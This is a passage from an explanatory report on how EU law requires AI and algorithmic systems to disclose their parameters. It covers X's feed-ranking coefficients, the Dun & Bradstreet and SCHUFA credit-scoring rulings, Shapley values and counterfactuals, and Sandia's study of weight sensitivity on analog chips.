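The duty to document general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that signs the code can still face further questions. The Commission and the board of member states' representatives have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would. The AI Office can therefore decide that a particular 400-word answer is not enough.

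The rules for high-risk systems were also due to begin in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them shortly before that date. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and setting up national supervisory authorities.

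The amendment changes two other annexes and adds a new one, but it leaves Annexes IV and XI, and so this clause, as they were. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, but the description also fits this clause, which now applies later and is no clearer.

Two provisions in Regulation 2026/1744 affect who must document the relevance of a system's parameters, and how fully. Small companies could already provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, and the first provision extends that option to somewhat larger ones. The Commission has to design the form, so it will have to decide what a simplified account of the parameters' relevance looks like. Under the second provision, the Act's requirements do not apply to a high-risk system put on the market before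 the new dates unless the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A bank could therefore go on for years using a credit-scoring network put on the market in 2027 without anyone having to document its parameters.

The Commission could clarify the requirement without another law, because it can amend both annexes itself, subject to objections from Parliament and the Council. It must also issue guidelines on the articles that include the documentation duty for high-risk systems. The first official interpretation might instead come from enforcement. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It may order these providers to explain their systems, and it must publish its decisions when it finds a violation.

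### The French rule on administrative decisions

French law contains a similar phrase that is easier to comply with. Since 2017, a public authority that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm has had to disclose the processing parameters and any weighting if that person asks. The code governing relations between the public and the administration requires the authority to apply the parameters to the person's situation and present them intelligibly. The authority must also state which data it used and how far the algorithm contributed to the decision. Secrets protected by law are exempt.

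Disclosing the parameters and their weighting works well for a scoring formula. Suppose a town allocates nursery places by points, with 10 for each working parent, 5 for a sibling already at the nursery and 1 for each month on the waiting list. A family with two working parents, no sibling at the nursery and eight recorded months has 28 points, and the last place goes to a family with 29. If the parents receive the parameters and their weighting, they can repeat the calculation and, if they have actually waited ten months, show that their total should have been 30.

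The weights fully describe how each factor affects the score because the points add up. Each month is worth one point, whatever the parents' jobs. In the earlier loan formula, the effect of interest rates depended on the applicant's savings, so no single weight could describe it. Neural networks contain many such interactions. An authority that used a neural network could list the inputs, but it could not give each a fixed weight that would let a citizen check the result.

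France's Constitutional Council addressed part of this problem in 2018, when it reviewed a law that allowed more decisions by algorithm alone. It held that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. It also ruled out relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. A network whose weights stay fixed after training might fall outside that prohibition, but the authority would still have to give the detailed explanation and could not let the network decide alone without one.

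## X's feed and the duty to publish "main parameters"

A family can check the nursery score because it is a sum of points. X, formerly Twitter, orders its users' feeds with a similar formula, but a large neural network supplies the numbers that go into it. EU law requires X to tell users the "main parameters" of this system. X has published far more than that, including code, so outsiders can see which part of the system, the formula or the network, a list of parameters describes well.

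### A duty to explain

The duty is in Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. It covers recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. A platform must set out the main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have for changing them. It must explain why a user sees particular content, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

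This wording is clearer than the AI Act's clause about what a parameter is. A list of neural network weights would not explain why a post appeared, so the article can only sensibly mean inputs or ranking criteria. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent and location as examples in *DSA decoded 10*, and adds that platforms need not list every parameter. Anyone can read what platforms publish under this article, whereas the documentation under the AI Act is confidential.

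The phrase "main parameters" had already appeared in the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its ranking rules protect only businesses that use a platform, such as hotels on a booking site, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines on the regulation define main parameters broadly, to include general criteria, processes, signals built into an algorithm, and any mechanism that adjusts or demotes a result.

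The Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies the idea to people who get their work through an app. A delivery company must tell its couriers the main parameters its automated systems use and their relative importance. It must also explain how a courier's own data or behaviour influences the decisions. A courier who learns that refusing jobs counts for more than customer ratings can act on that. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

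### The first audits

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also undergo an independent audit every year. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compares the first round to financial audits in which auditors rely on their own discretion because they have no standard definitions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published Chapman's analysis, says platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently. This happened even though three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025).

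The auditors did little to settle what "main parameters" means. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that they were reluctant to interpret the law and that platforms set the benchmarks for their own compliance. An auditor of X would have to decide whether its main parameters are the user actions it predicts, the data it predicts them from, or the adjustments it makes afterwards. X could list any one of these in full without telling users about the other two.

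### A score made of predicted actions

X released much of the code behind its For You feed in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how it worked. Each time a user opened the feed, the software gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model narrowed them down. For each remaining post, a neural network then estimated the chance that this user would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The post's score was a weighted sum of these chances, with one term for each action:

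score = c₁ × P(action 1) + c₂ × P(action 2) + …

The multipliers X calls "weights" are coefficients the company sets, not weights in the neural network. Each corresponds to an action any user would recognise. Li and Gao describe making the predictions as a forecasting task and setting the coefficients as a judgement by the platform.

In 2023, the coefficient was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking one post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For a second post, the chances are 20 percent and 0.2 percent. Ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

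first post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

second post: 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.127

The first post ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. Nobody could have reliably worked out this preference by using the feed. The coefficients show that X valued a predicted reply 27 times as much as an equally probable like. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) discusses documentation that puts the factor at 150 if the post's author was also likely to engage with the reply.

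### The coefficients that are public now

Accounts of what X discloses differ, mainly because they describe different releases. Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version of the original code, which lists 30 coefficients, all set to 0. X's servers replace the zeros with the real values when the feed runs, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions X predicts but not how it weights them.

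In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the January code did not help anyone trying to understand how X works. A larger update followed on 15 May. Its notes (X, 2026) give the same weighted sum and name 15 predicted actions, from likes to reports, but do not give the values of the coefficients.

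The values came out in August 2026. Li and Gao report that X cut the coefficient for a reply from 13.5 to 5. Social Media Today lists several others, and the 2023 figure for a report comes from helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*:

| Predicted action | Coefficient in 2023 | Coefficient in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | about 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | about 5 |
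| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The August list also gives about 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −59 for muting the author and −31 for blocking them.

With the new coefficients, the first post in the example scores 0.10 and the second 0.11, so their order reverses. The two posts tie when the coefficient for a reply is 6.25. If the new network predicts much the same chances as the old one, a reader can tell from one published number that X has shifted its feed away from posts that provoke replies and towards posts that people like.

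Even this coefficient isn't the same for everyone. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, describes a bonus of 15 when the user and the author follow each other and the post is not itself a reply or a repost. With the bonus, the coefficient for a reply is 20, the two posts score 0.25 and 0.14, and the first ranks higher again.

### Large coefficients and rare actions

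These numbers are easy to misread. CSMaP's early analysis, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, said a reply was worth 27 retweets, when it was worth 27 likes. After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR points out that a comment in X's code contradicts this. The formula multiplies each coefficient by the chance that this particular user will take the action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already received.

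The comment also explains that the coefficients adjust for how often people take each action. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one would hardly affect the score without a very large multiplier. Ranking the actions by coefficient therefore doesn't show which ones influence the score most.

Sensitivity analysis can separate the size of a coefficient from its effect on the score. Suppose that, across the posts X considers for one user, the chance of a like has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the chance of a report has one of 0.00005. Multiplying each by its coefficient gives standard deviations of 0.025 for likes and about 0.012 for reports. Likes would then contribute more than four times as much variance to the score as reports, even though their coefficient is 468 times smaller.

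The two spreads in this example are invented, but X has the real ones in its logs. It could publish each term's contribution without running the network again, because a sum has no interactions between its terms. The contributions would not add up exactly to the total, since the same posts often attract both likes and replies, but they would show users each term's relative importance, which the raw coefficients do not.

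X also adjusts the score after adding it up. According to JOPR, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. If several posts by one author are candidates for the feed, the second keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. Under the Commission's definition for the Platform-to-Business Regulation, such adjustments can be main parameters too, so publishing the coefficients alone would be incomplete.

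### Testing a different formula

Publishing the formula allowed outsiders to experiment with it. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and simulated how posts from the 2024 American election would spread under different scoring rules. They classed each post as low or high in credibility based on the websites it linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46 percent with high-credibility ones.

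In a weighted sum, enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao argue that this helps low-credibility posts spread. In the simulation, changing the coefficients did little to reduce these posts' advantage and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink under a rule that scales down a post's score unless the network predicts enough replies and quotes.

The result comes from a simulation, and X's real users might react differently. But it suggests that the choice to add the terms together mattered more than their coefficients, so a regulator who studied only the coefficients would miss the more important choice.

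### Why the network predicts a reply

The coefficients show how much weight X gives a 1 percent chance of a reply, but not why the network predicted 1 percent for one post and 0.2 percent for another. A user would need to know the reason for that difference to understand why a particular post appeared.

X's paid checkmark is an example of a criterion that moved from the formula into the network. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who had bought a checkmark by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. A programmer could read this in the code, and X could have stated it in one sentence of its terms. The 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers, but it passes the author's checkmark status to the network as an input. The checkmark might now raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference, depending on what the network learned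 in training.

In 2023, the network's inputs at least had names. Engineers had designed several thousand of them to describe the user, the author, the post and past engagement. The 2026 system replaces them with a transformer adapted from Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI. It uses a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how they will react to each new post. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". X could still tell users that their past activity determines what they see, which is true but gives them little to act on.

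According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, experts who reviewed the new code for Germany's Science Media Center considered its publication not very informative, partly because it is unclear what data the AI learned from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made a similar point about the 2023 release, arguing that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained with the same algorithm on different data.

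X still keeps the trained weights of its live network secret, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release. Its May update included a much smaller trained version. If X published the live network's weights, researchers could run the network on their own posts and see which changes affect its predictions, or try the methods for tracing a single answer through a model.

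### The Commission's investigation

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows regulators to demand an explanation of how the recommender system of a very large platform such as X works, and it allows approved researchers to request data that isn't public. Bekavac and Mayer drew up a list of things to request, including the scores of matched posts with the author's checkmark status switched on and off. Comparing these scores would measure how much the checkmark influences the network's predictions, without anyone having to interpret a weight.

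In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros over the misleading design of its checkmark, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, but not over its ranking. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and extended one begun in 2023 to cover X's recommender system, including the switch to a Grok-based model. Both investigations concern whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks its systems create. That duty is separate from Article 27, so even a finding against X might not establish what a main parameter is.

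The Grok investigation followed a scandal in which X users used the chatbot to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the investigation's outcome as open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had not announced a decision on the recommender system either.

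## An Austrian credit check and the influence of a person's data

X must give its users a general account of how their feeds work, but when an automated system refuses someone a loan or a contract, she can demand an explanation of her own result. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. The leading judgment on it arose from a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

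### CK's phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply it.

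The company pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Even if true, this would not have explained her score, because equal weights don't produce equal influence, as X's coefficients show. The information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what the company had told the operator.

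The company supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and this time the court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the data behind each factor, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court whether people must be told, among other things, "the influence of these parameters and input variables on the calculated rating", which is very nearly a request for a sensitivity analysis.

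On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22, that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges adopted neither list. A company does not meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

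The judges also suggested that, for credit scoring, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also presents this as an option that "could in particular be appropriate", so companies may explain their scores in other ways.

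### The right after a refusal

Later rulings have mostly concerned who can use the right. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set aside a decision that had favoured a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had not established that any automated decision about him followed the lookup, and the possibility of one was not enough.

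Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four similar cases brought against the credit bureau SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA had sent each claimant a table of recent scores with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or the length of the credit history, but the table did not show how the ratings combined. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against one another if the score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with the person. SCHUFA cannot refuse by making a general claim of business secrecy. It nevertheless won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine the scores case by case.

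Rejected customers rarely know how much a score mattered to the bank. The German judges therefore introduced a presumption that the score caused the refusal if SCHUFA transmitted it shortly beforehand. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this but objects that people get an explanation of the calculation only once they have lost the loan or the flat. Someone who wants to correct a misleading score before applying gets none.

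Two months after the judgment in CK's case, a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered a credit agency to pay a woman 3,000 euros in damages over data protection claims but dismissed the rest of her case.

A German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to Blasek's (2025) summary in conference slides, an earlier draft would have required agencies to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most affect a score. Blasek also reported that SCHUFA's older scores used more than 250 criteria. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing those scores with one that uses twelve.

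### Testing one person's data

The Court's suggestion describes a local sensitivity analysis on inputs. The company changes something in CK's record and runs the unchanged system again. Each test takes one run, and the method works equally well for a points table and a neural network. Nobody has to invent a range for a weight, and CK can reply that her address is out of date or that her age should not count.

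Like any local result, the answer holds only for CK's own record. The judges did not specify which changes a company should test, how large they should be, or whether to make them one at a time or together.

A counterfactual explanation settles this by working backwards from the result the person wanted. Scholbeck and colleagues define it as a search for the smallest changes in the inputs that produce a chosen prediction. A refused applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month and has two open loans might learn that the company would have accepted her with an income of 2,300 euros, or with only one loan, and she can act on either. But somebody has to decide how many euros count as one loan before the computer can compare the two changes. The search may also return a change that nobody can make, such as being ten years younger. The applicant couldn't follow that advice, but it would be valuable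 to her if she suspected discrimination.

Shapley values instead divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a system estimates an applicant's chance of approval, and an analyst reveals the applicant's data to it in stages. For data not yet revealed, the analyst averages the estimate over other applicants' values.

| Data revealed | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.4 |
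| Address | 0.3 |
| Income and address | 0.1 |

Her data lower the chance by 0.4 in total. If the analyst reveals income first, it lowers the chance by 0.1. If the address comes first, income lowers the chance by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.15. The address lowers the chance by 0.2 when it comes first and by 0.3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.25. The two values add up to −0.4.

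With more inputs, the analyst averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) sets out four conditions that only this rule meets together: the shares add up to the whole, inputs with identical effects get identical shares, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. An exact calculation needs the result for every combination of known and unknown inputs, which means 4,096 results for twelve criteria and about 10⁷⁵ for 250. Software therefore has to estimate the shares when there are many inputs.

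An input's share, or Shapley value, can differ from the effect of ignoring that input, though the two are easily confused. If the system ignored this applicant's income, her chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase of 0.2, whereas income's share is 0.15. Together, income and address lower her chance by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.1 and 0.2). Ignoring income would remove all of this extra reduction, but income's Shapley value includes only half of it.

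### Interpretation as sensitivity analysis

Counterfactuals and Shapley values came to credit scoring through machine learning, whose researchers developed their methods largely apart from people who analyse simulators. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that these machine learning researchers have been doing sensitivity analysis all along. Their paper describes machine learning as a chain of functions. Training turns data and hyperparameters into a model, the model turns inputs into predictions, and an explanation method turns the model and the method's own settings into an explanation. Interpretation methods measure how the output of a function in this chain responds to its inputs.

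In 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a way to divide a function into single and joint effects, and Sobol' indices are based on it. Machine learning researchers later redeveloped part of it as partial dependence, the average prediction at each value of an input. Borgonovo and colleagues make the connection explicit for Shapley values. The Shapley formula gives a local explanation when applied to the gap between one person's prediction and a reference case, and global shares, like those for the loan formula with interest rates and savings, when applied to the variance of all predictions.

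Sensitivity analysts are expected to choose a method only after stating their question, for example which factor matters most or which factors they can fix without affecting the output. In machine learning, according to Scholbeck and colleagues, the method itself often determines what "importance" means, there is no true importance to check the scores against, and scores from different methods often cannot be compared. CK asked about her own refusal, and a ranking for all customers could put income first even if she was refused because of her address. Borgonovo and colleagues similarly note that the features that matter most to one policyholder's insurance premium may differ from those that matter across the whole portfolio.

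Scholbeck and colleagues define sensitivity analysis so broadly that almost any what-if test qualifies, so the label does not guarantee quality. They do not claim that the definition covers every conceivable interpretation. They also note that analysts can often vary a simulator's inputs freely, while a trained model has learned from data in which the inputs vary together.

### Correlated data

A hypothetical lender's system uses only an applicant's address, and gives a chance of 0.8 in the north of a town and 0.2 in the south. Half of the applicants live in each part, and half have low incomes. Nine in ten low earners live in the south, and nine in ten high earners live in the north. A low earner from the south applies and gets 0.2.

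To calculate Shapley values, the analyst has to decide which addresses to substitute for hers when only her income is known. Drawing addresses from all applicants gives an average chance of 0.5, the same as when nothing about her is known. Drawing them only from other low earners gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, because most of them live in the south.

| Source of the missing data | Share of income | Share of address |
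|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | −0.30 |
| Applicants with the same known data | −0.12 | −0.18 |

Both rows add up to −0.30 and describe the same system and the same person. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but income and address rarely are. The top row fits the Court's suggestion, since a different income would not have changed the result. A regulator who wants to know whether the system disadvantages poor people would learn more from the bottom row.

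In the top row, mixing one person's income with another's address can create applicants unlike anyone in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that predictions for such applicants do not reflect any real process.

### Different methods, different rankings

Correlation is not needed for methods to disagree. In De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, the test case is a formula that anyone can check by hand:

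Y = 100·X₁ + 50·X₂ + 50·X₃

All three inputs are independent and average 0. For a person with the values 1, 2 and 2, each term contributes 100, and the inputs have about equal Shapley values. The δ-XAI index ranks X₂ and X₃ first and X₁ last. It measures how much more likely this output becomes when an input is fixed at the person's value, and a value of 2 is much rarer than a value of 1.

De Carlo and colleagues then raised the coefficient of X₁ to 1,000 and considered a person whose values were 0, 0 and 2. Shapley values ranked X₃ highest, because only X₃ differs from the average. The new index ranked X₁ highest, because an output near 100 would be unlikely if X₁ were not close to 0. A company that must name the "most important" factor could defend naming either X₁ or X₃.

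### What a share cannot establish

Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the person's result and the reference, which limits what they can reveal about the effect of a change. Take two systems that use only income. Both give a chance of 0.3 at the applicant's income of 2,000 euros and 0.5 at the reference income of 3,000 euros. In one, the chance rises steadily between these incomes, while in the other it falls to 0.2 at 2,200 euros before rising. Income's share is −0.2 in both, but a raise of 200 euros would help her with one system and hurt her with the other. She can't work out from the share which system she is dealing with, however carefully it is calculated, but running the system once with 2,200 euros would show her.

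A share also doesn't show whether the refusal was justified. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany have shown that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. In CK's case, for example, an accurate account of the score would look the same whether or not she would have paid the 10 euros a month. Scholbeck and colleagues also point out that a predictive model alone cannot establish whether an input causes the real outcome.

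### Explanations that a company can tune

The company that calculates the shares also chooses the comparison group. If it would rather not mention the address, it can compare the applicant with people from her own district. Replacing her address with theirs then changes nothing, so an explanation in which every number is correct would give the address a share of exactly zero, even if the address decided the case.

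Small shifts in the group's average can matter too. In one of De Carlo and colleagues' tests, X₂ and X₃ had the same coefficient and the same value, 0.1, but the Shapley calculation gave X₃ a smaller, negative share. For a formula like this, a variable's share is its coefficient times the person's value minus the group's average, so X₃'s share would turn negative if its average in the sample were slightly above 0.1.

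Counterfactuals also let the company choose what to report, since many different changes may get a refused applicant approved and the company can report the least embarrassing one. A dishonest company could go further and build a system that recognises the artificial applicants used in Shapley calculations, scores them with a harmless formula, and uses the address only for real people.

The law offers some protection by requiring an explanation to describe the procedure "actually applied", which rules out describing a harmless substitute. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have helped to expose such a substitute, but the Court of Justice did not require companies to give the list to the person being scored. An authority or court can still examine protected material. It could also fix the comparison group in advance, or choose changes to CK's record and have the company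 rerun the live system with them. A rerun needs no comparison group and does not divide interaction effects among inputs, so it is harder to tune than a Shapley value and easier for CK to understand.

SCHUFA's move from more than 250 criteria to twelve may do more to make scores understandable than any of these methods. If a score is a sum of points, a customer can add it up, as with the nursery score, and there are no interactions to dispute. The change reduces accuracy only if the discarded criteria and their interactions improved the predictions, which a lender can test on old loans.

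### When the input is a long prompt

A bank could instead give a language model the applicant's letter, her account statements and several pages of instructions, and ask whether to lend. Such a prompt can easily run to 10,000 tokens, and the next applicant's prompt will contain different tokens. There is no fixed list of inputs to rank, and there are far too many possible combinations to compute.

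Single words also make poor inputs. In "she has never missed a payment", deleting "never" turns a recommendation into a warning. Giving "never" a high score and "missed" a low one would split one fact into two opposing influences. The analyst must also decide how to represent a missing word. For a missing income, the analyst can average over other applicants' incomes, but deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it can change what the rest of the sentence means.

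Long documents also repeat information. Suppose the model would recommend the loan with a probability of 0.3 if the prompt left out the applicant's permanent job, and 0.7 if it mentioned the job once or twice. If the prompt mentions it twice, deleting either mention leaves the probability at 0.7, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each mention 0.2, which is better, but the applicant wants to know how much the job affected the recommendation, rather than how much each sentence did.

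Analysts of simulators have long handled such problems by grouping inputs. Treating the prompt as ten sections reduces the combinations to 1,024, although the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. For an individual applicant, the Court's suggestion remains more practical. The bank can change "permanent" to "temporary" everywhere the job appears, keep the rest of the file consistent, and run both versions many times, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently. If the model recommends the loan in 15 of 20 runs with the permanent job and in 3 of 20 with the temporary one, the applicant learns something she can use, and nobody has to score words or trace them through the model.

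## Sensitivity indices for every weight of two small networks

Portone and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, estimated the first-order index of every weight in two small neural networks. This index is the share of the output's variance that the weight explains on its own. Finding out how an input affected the output, such as how an applicant's income affected her credit score, is a different calculation that doesn't require looking at the weights.

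### An engineering reason to rank weights

The team studies analog chips, which save energy by doing multiplication directly in an electrical circuit. These chips suit satellites and mobile devices, which have limited power. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a tiny memory device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each device is the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet in one wire add up, so the wire carries the weighted sum for a neuron.

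Nobody can set a conductance exactly. If training produced a weight of 0.50, the device may end up at 0.49 or 0.52. Setting it more precisely takes more rounds of adjustment and so more energy, so an engineer wants to know which weights need the extra precision.

Portone and colleagues simulated the chip. Their first network searches 10-by-10-pixel satellite images for a bright spot and outputs whether there is one, how bright it is, and its two coordinates. The second sorts colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats and ships. Miao and Matveev judged a global analysis of the inputs practically impossible for pictures of this size, and the second network has 57 times as many weights as each picture has inputs.

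### Sorting random samples into bins

With N = 1,000, pick-freeze would take about 174 million runs of the image classifier. The team could not have used it anyway, because it requires changing one weight while holding the others fixed, and the simulator, like the physical chip, only produces complete random sets of conductances.

They therefore used a method that works with any random samples. The simulator produces N versions of the network, each with slightly different errors in its weights. The team runs every version on the same test images and records the output. To score one weight, they sort the versions into 50 bins by the value of that weight. Within a narrow bin the weight hardly varies, so nearly all the remaining variance in the output comes from the other weights. The estimated index is

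Ŝᵢ = 1 − (average variance within the bins) / (variance of all the outputs)

where each bin counts in proportion to the number of samples in it. In the earlier loan formula, X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, the total variance is 5. Sorting by income leaves a variance of 4 within each narrow bin, which gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Sorting by interest rates leaves an average of 5, which gives 0. Both are the correct first-order indices, so the method also misses the interaction between interest rates and savings.

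To score the next weight, the team sorts the same samples again, so it needs only N runs however many weights the network has.

The bins also introduce an error. The weight still varies noticeably within a wide bin, and the formula attributes the resulting variance to the other weights, so the index comes out too low. Earlier versions of the method put an equal number of samples in each bin, which makes the outer bins wide because extreme values are rare. In some of the team's tests, the error was still there with 100,000 samples. Bins of equal width did better in those tests, and the team used them for the satellite network.

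Memory was the next obstacle. A batch of 10,000 samples of the classifier's weights takes about 13 gigabytes, so the 750,000 samples the team used would fill roughly a terabyte. Their streaming version keeps only three numbers for each bin: the count n, the mean output, and the sum of squared deviations from that mean, Q. When a new batch arrives, the computer combines the old and new values:

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (difference between the two means)²

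It can then discard the batch. For the whole classifier, these running totals take up only about 200 megabytes.

Finally, the team separates small effects from noise. A weight with no effect still gets a small positive or negative estimate by chance. True indices are never negative, so the team uses the negative estimates to measure the noise. It mirrors them around zero, calculates the standard deviation of the result, and discards every weight whose estimate is below four standard deviations. This cut-off is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

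### 209 weights and 1,205 weights

| | Satellite network | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Output measured | Average predicted brightness over 5,000 images | Share of 1,000 images classified correctly |
| Random samples | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Cut-off | 0.00065 | 0.000048 |
| Weights above the cut-off | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

For the satellite network, the ten highest indices add up to 0.52. Eight of those ten weights are in the first layer, which has only 72 weights. The network uses each of the 72 at 64 different positions in every image, which may be why errors in them matter so much. An engineer could program the 209 weights more precisely and save energy on the rest.

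The sum of 0.96 is uncertain. With a cut-off of three standard deviations instead of four, it rises to 1.14. True first-order indices cannot add up to more than 1, so some of the estimates must be too high. Any cut-off favours weights whose estimates are too high by chance. Portone and colleagues warn against treating the sums as accurate shares of the variance, and leave it to future work to verify how much variance the 209 weights account for. A simulation in which only those weights are precise would show whether the predictions become steadier.

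The list is also specific to one output. The last layer has 64 weights for each of the network's four outputs, so 192 of that layer's weights cannot affect the predicted brightness. They do help determine whether the network predicts a bright spot and where.

For the classifier, the hardware errors lowered average accuracy from 88.9 percent to about 68 percent. The second layer has 768 of the 1,205 retained weights, and their indices account for 0.24 of the total of 0.28. The satellite result might have suggested that the first layer would matter most, and the team cites this surprise as an example of what sensitivity analysis can reveal.

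The weights on the classifier's list leave most of the variance, 0.72, unexplained. Portone and colleagues think interactions are the likely reason, and they may well be right, given how non-linear the network is. But many small separate effects could produce the same result. The 172,923 discarded weights would account for all the missing variance if each had an index of about 0.000004, which is less than a tenth of the cut-off. Either way, a reader who knew all 1,205 weights on the list would still not know where most of the variation in accuracy comes from.

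Total indices would include the interactions, but the usual way to estimate them is pick-freeze, and versions of the binning method that estimate them need far more samples. A weight that acts only in combination with others can therefore be missing from both lists. The weights at the top of the lists do matter, because a weight's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, but the team concedes that these weights may not be the best set to program precisely.

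### Choosing a range for a weight

The two analyses were possible because the hardware determined a range for every weight. Error models for particular memory devices specify how much a conductance is likely to differ from its target. A language model on an ordinary digital computer has no such errors, so an auditor would have to invent a range for each weight.

The ranking of weights can depend on how much each weight is assumed to vary. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 2, and both inputs are 1. If both weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, they contribute equally to the variance of the neuron's sum. If each standard deviation is instead 10 percent of the weight, the standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.2, and the larger weight contributes 400 times as much variance. Portone and colleagues used a version of each rule. The size of the error depends on the conductance in the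 satellite network, but is the same for every conductance in the classifier. Each rule fits a particular device, and neither is more correct for a digital model.

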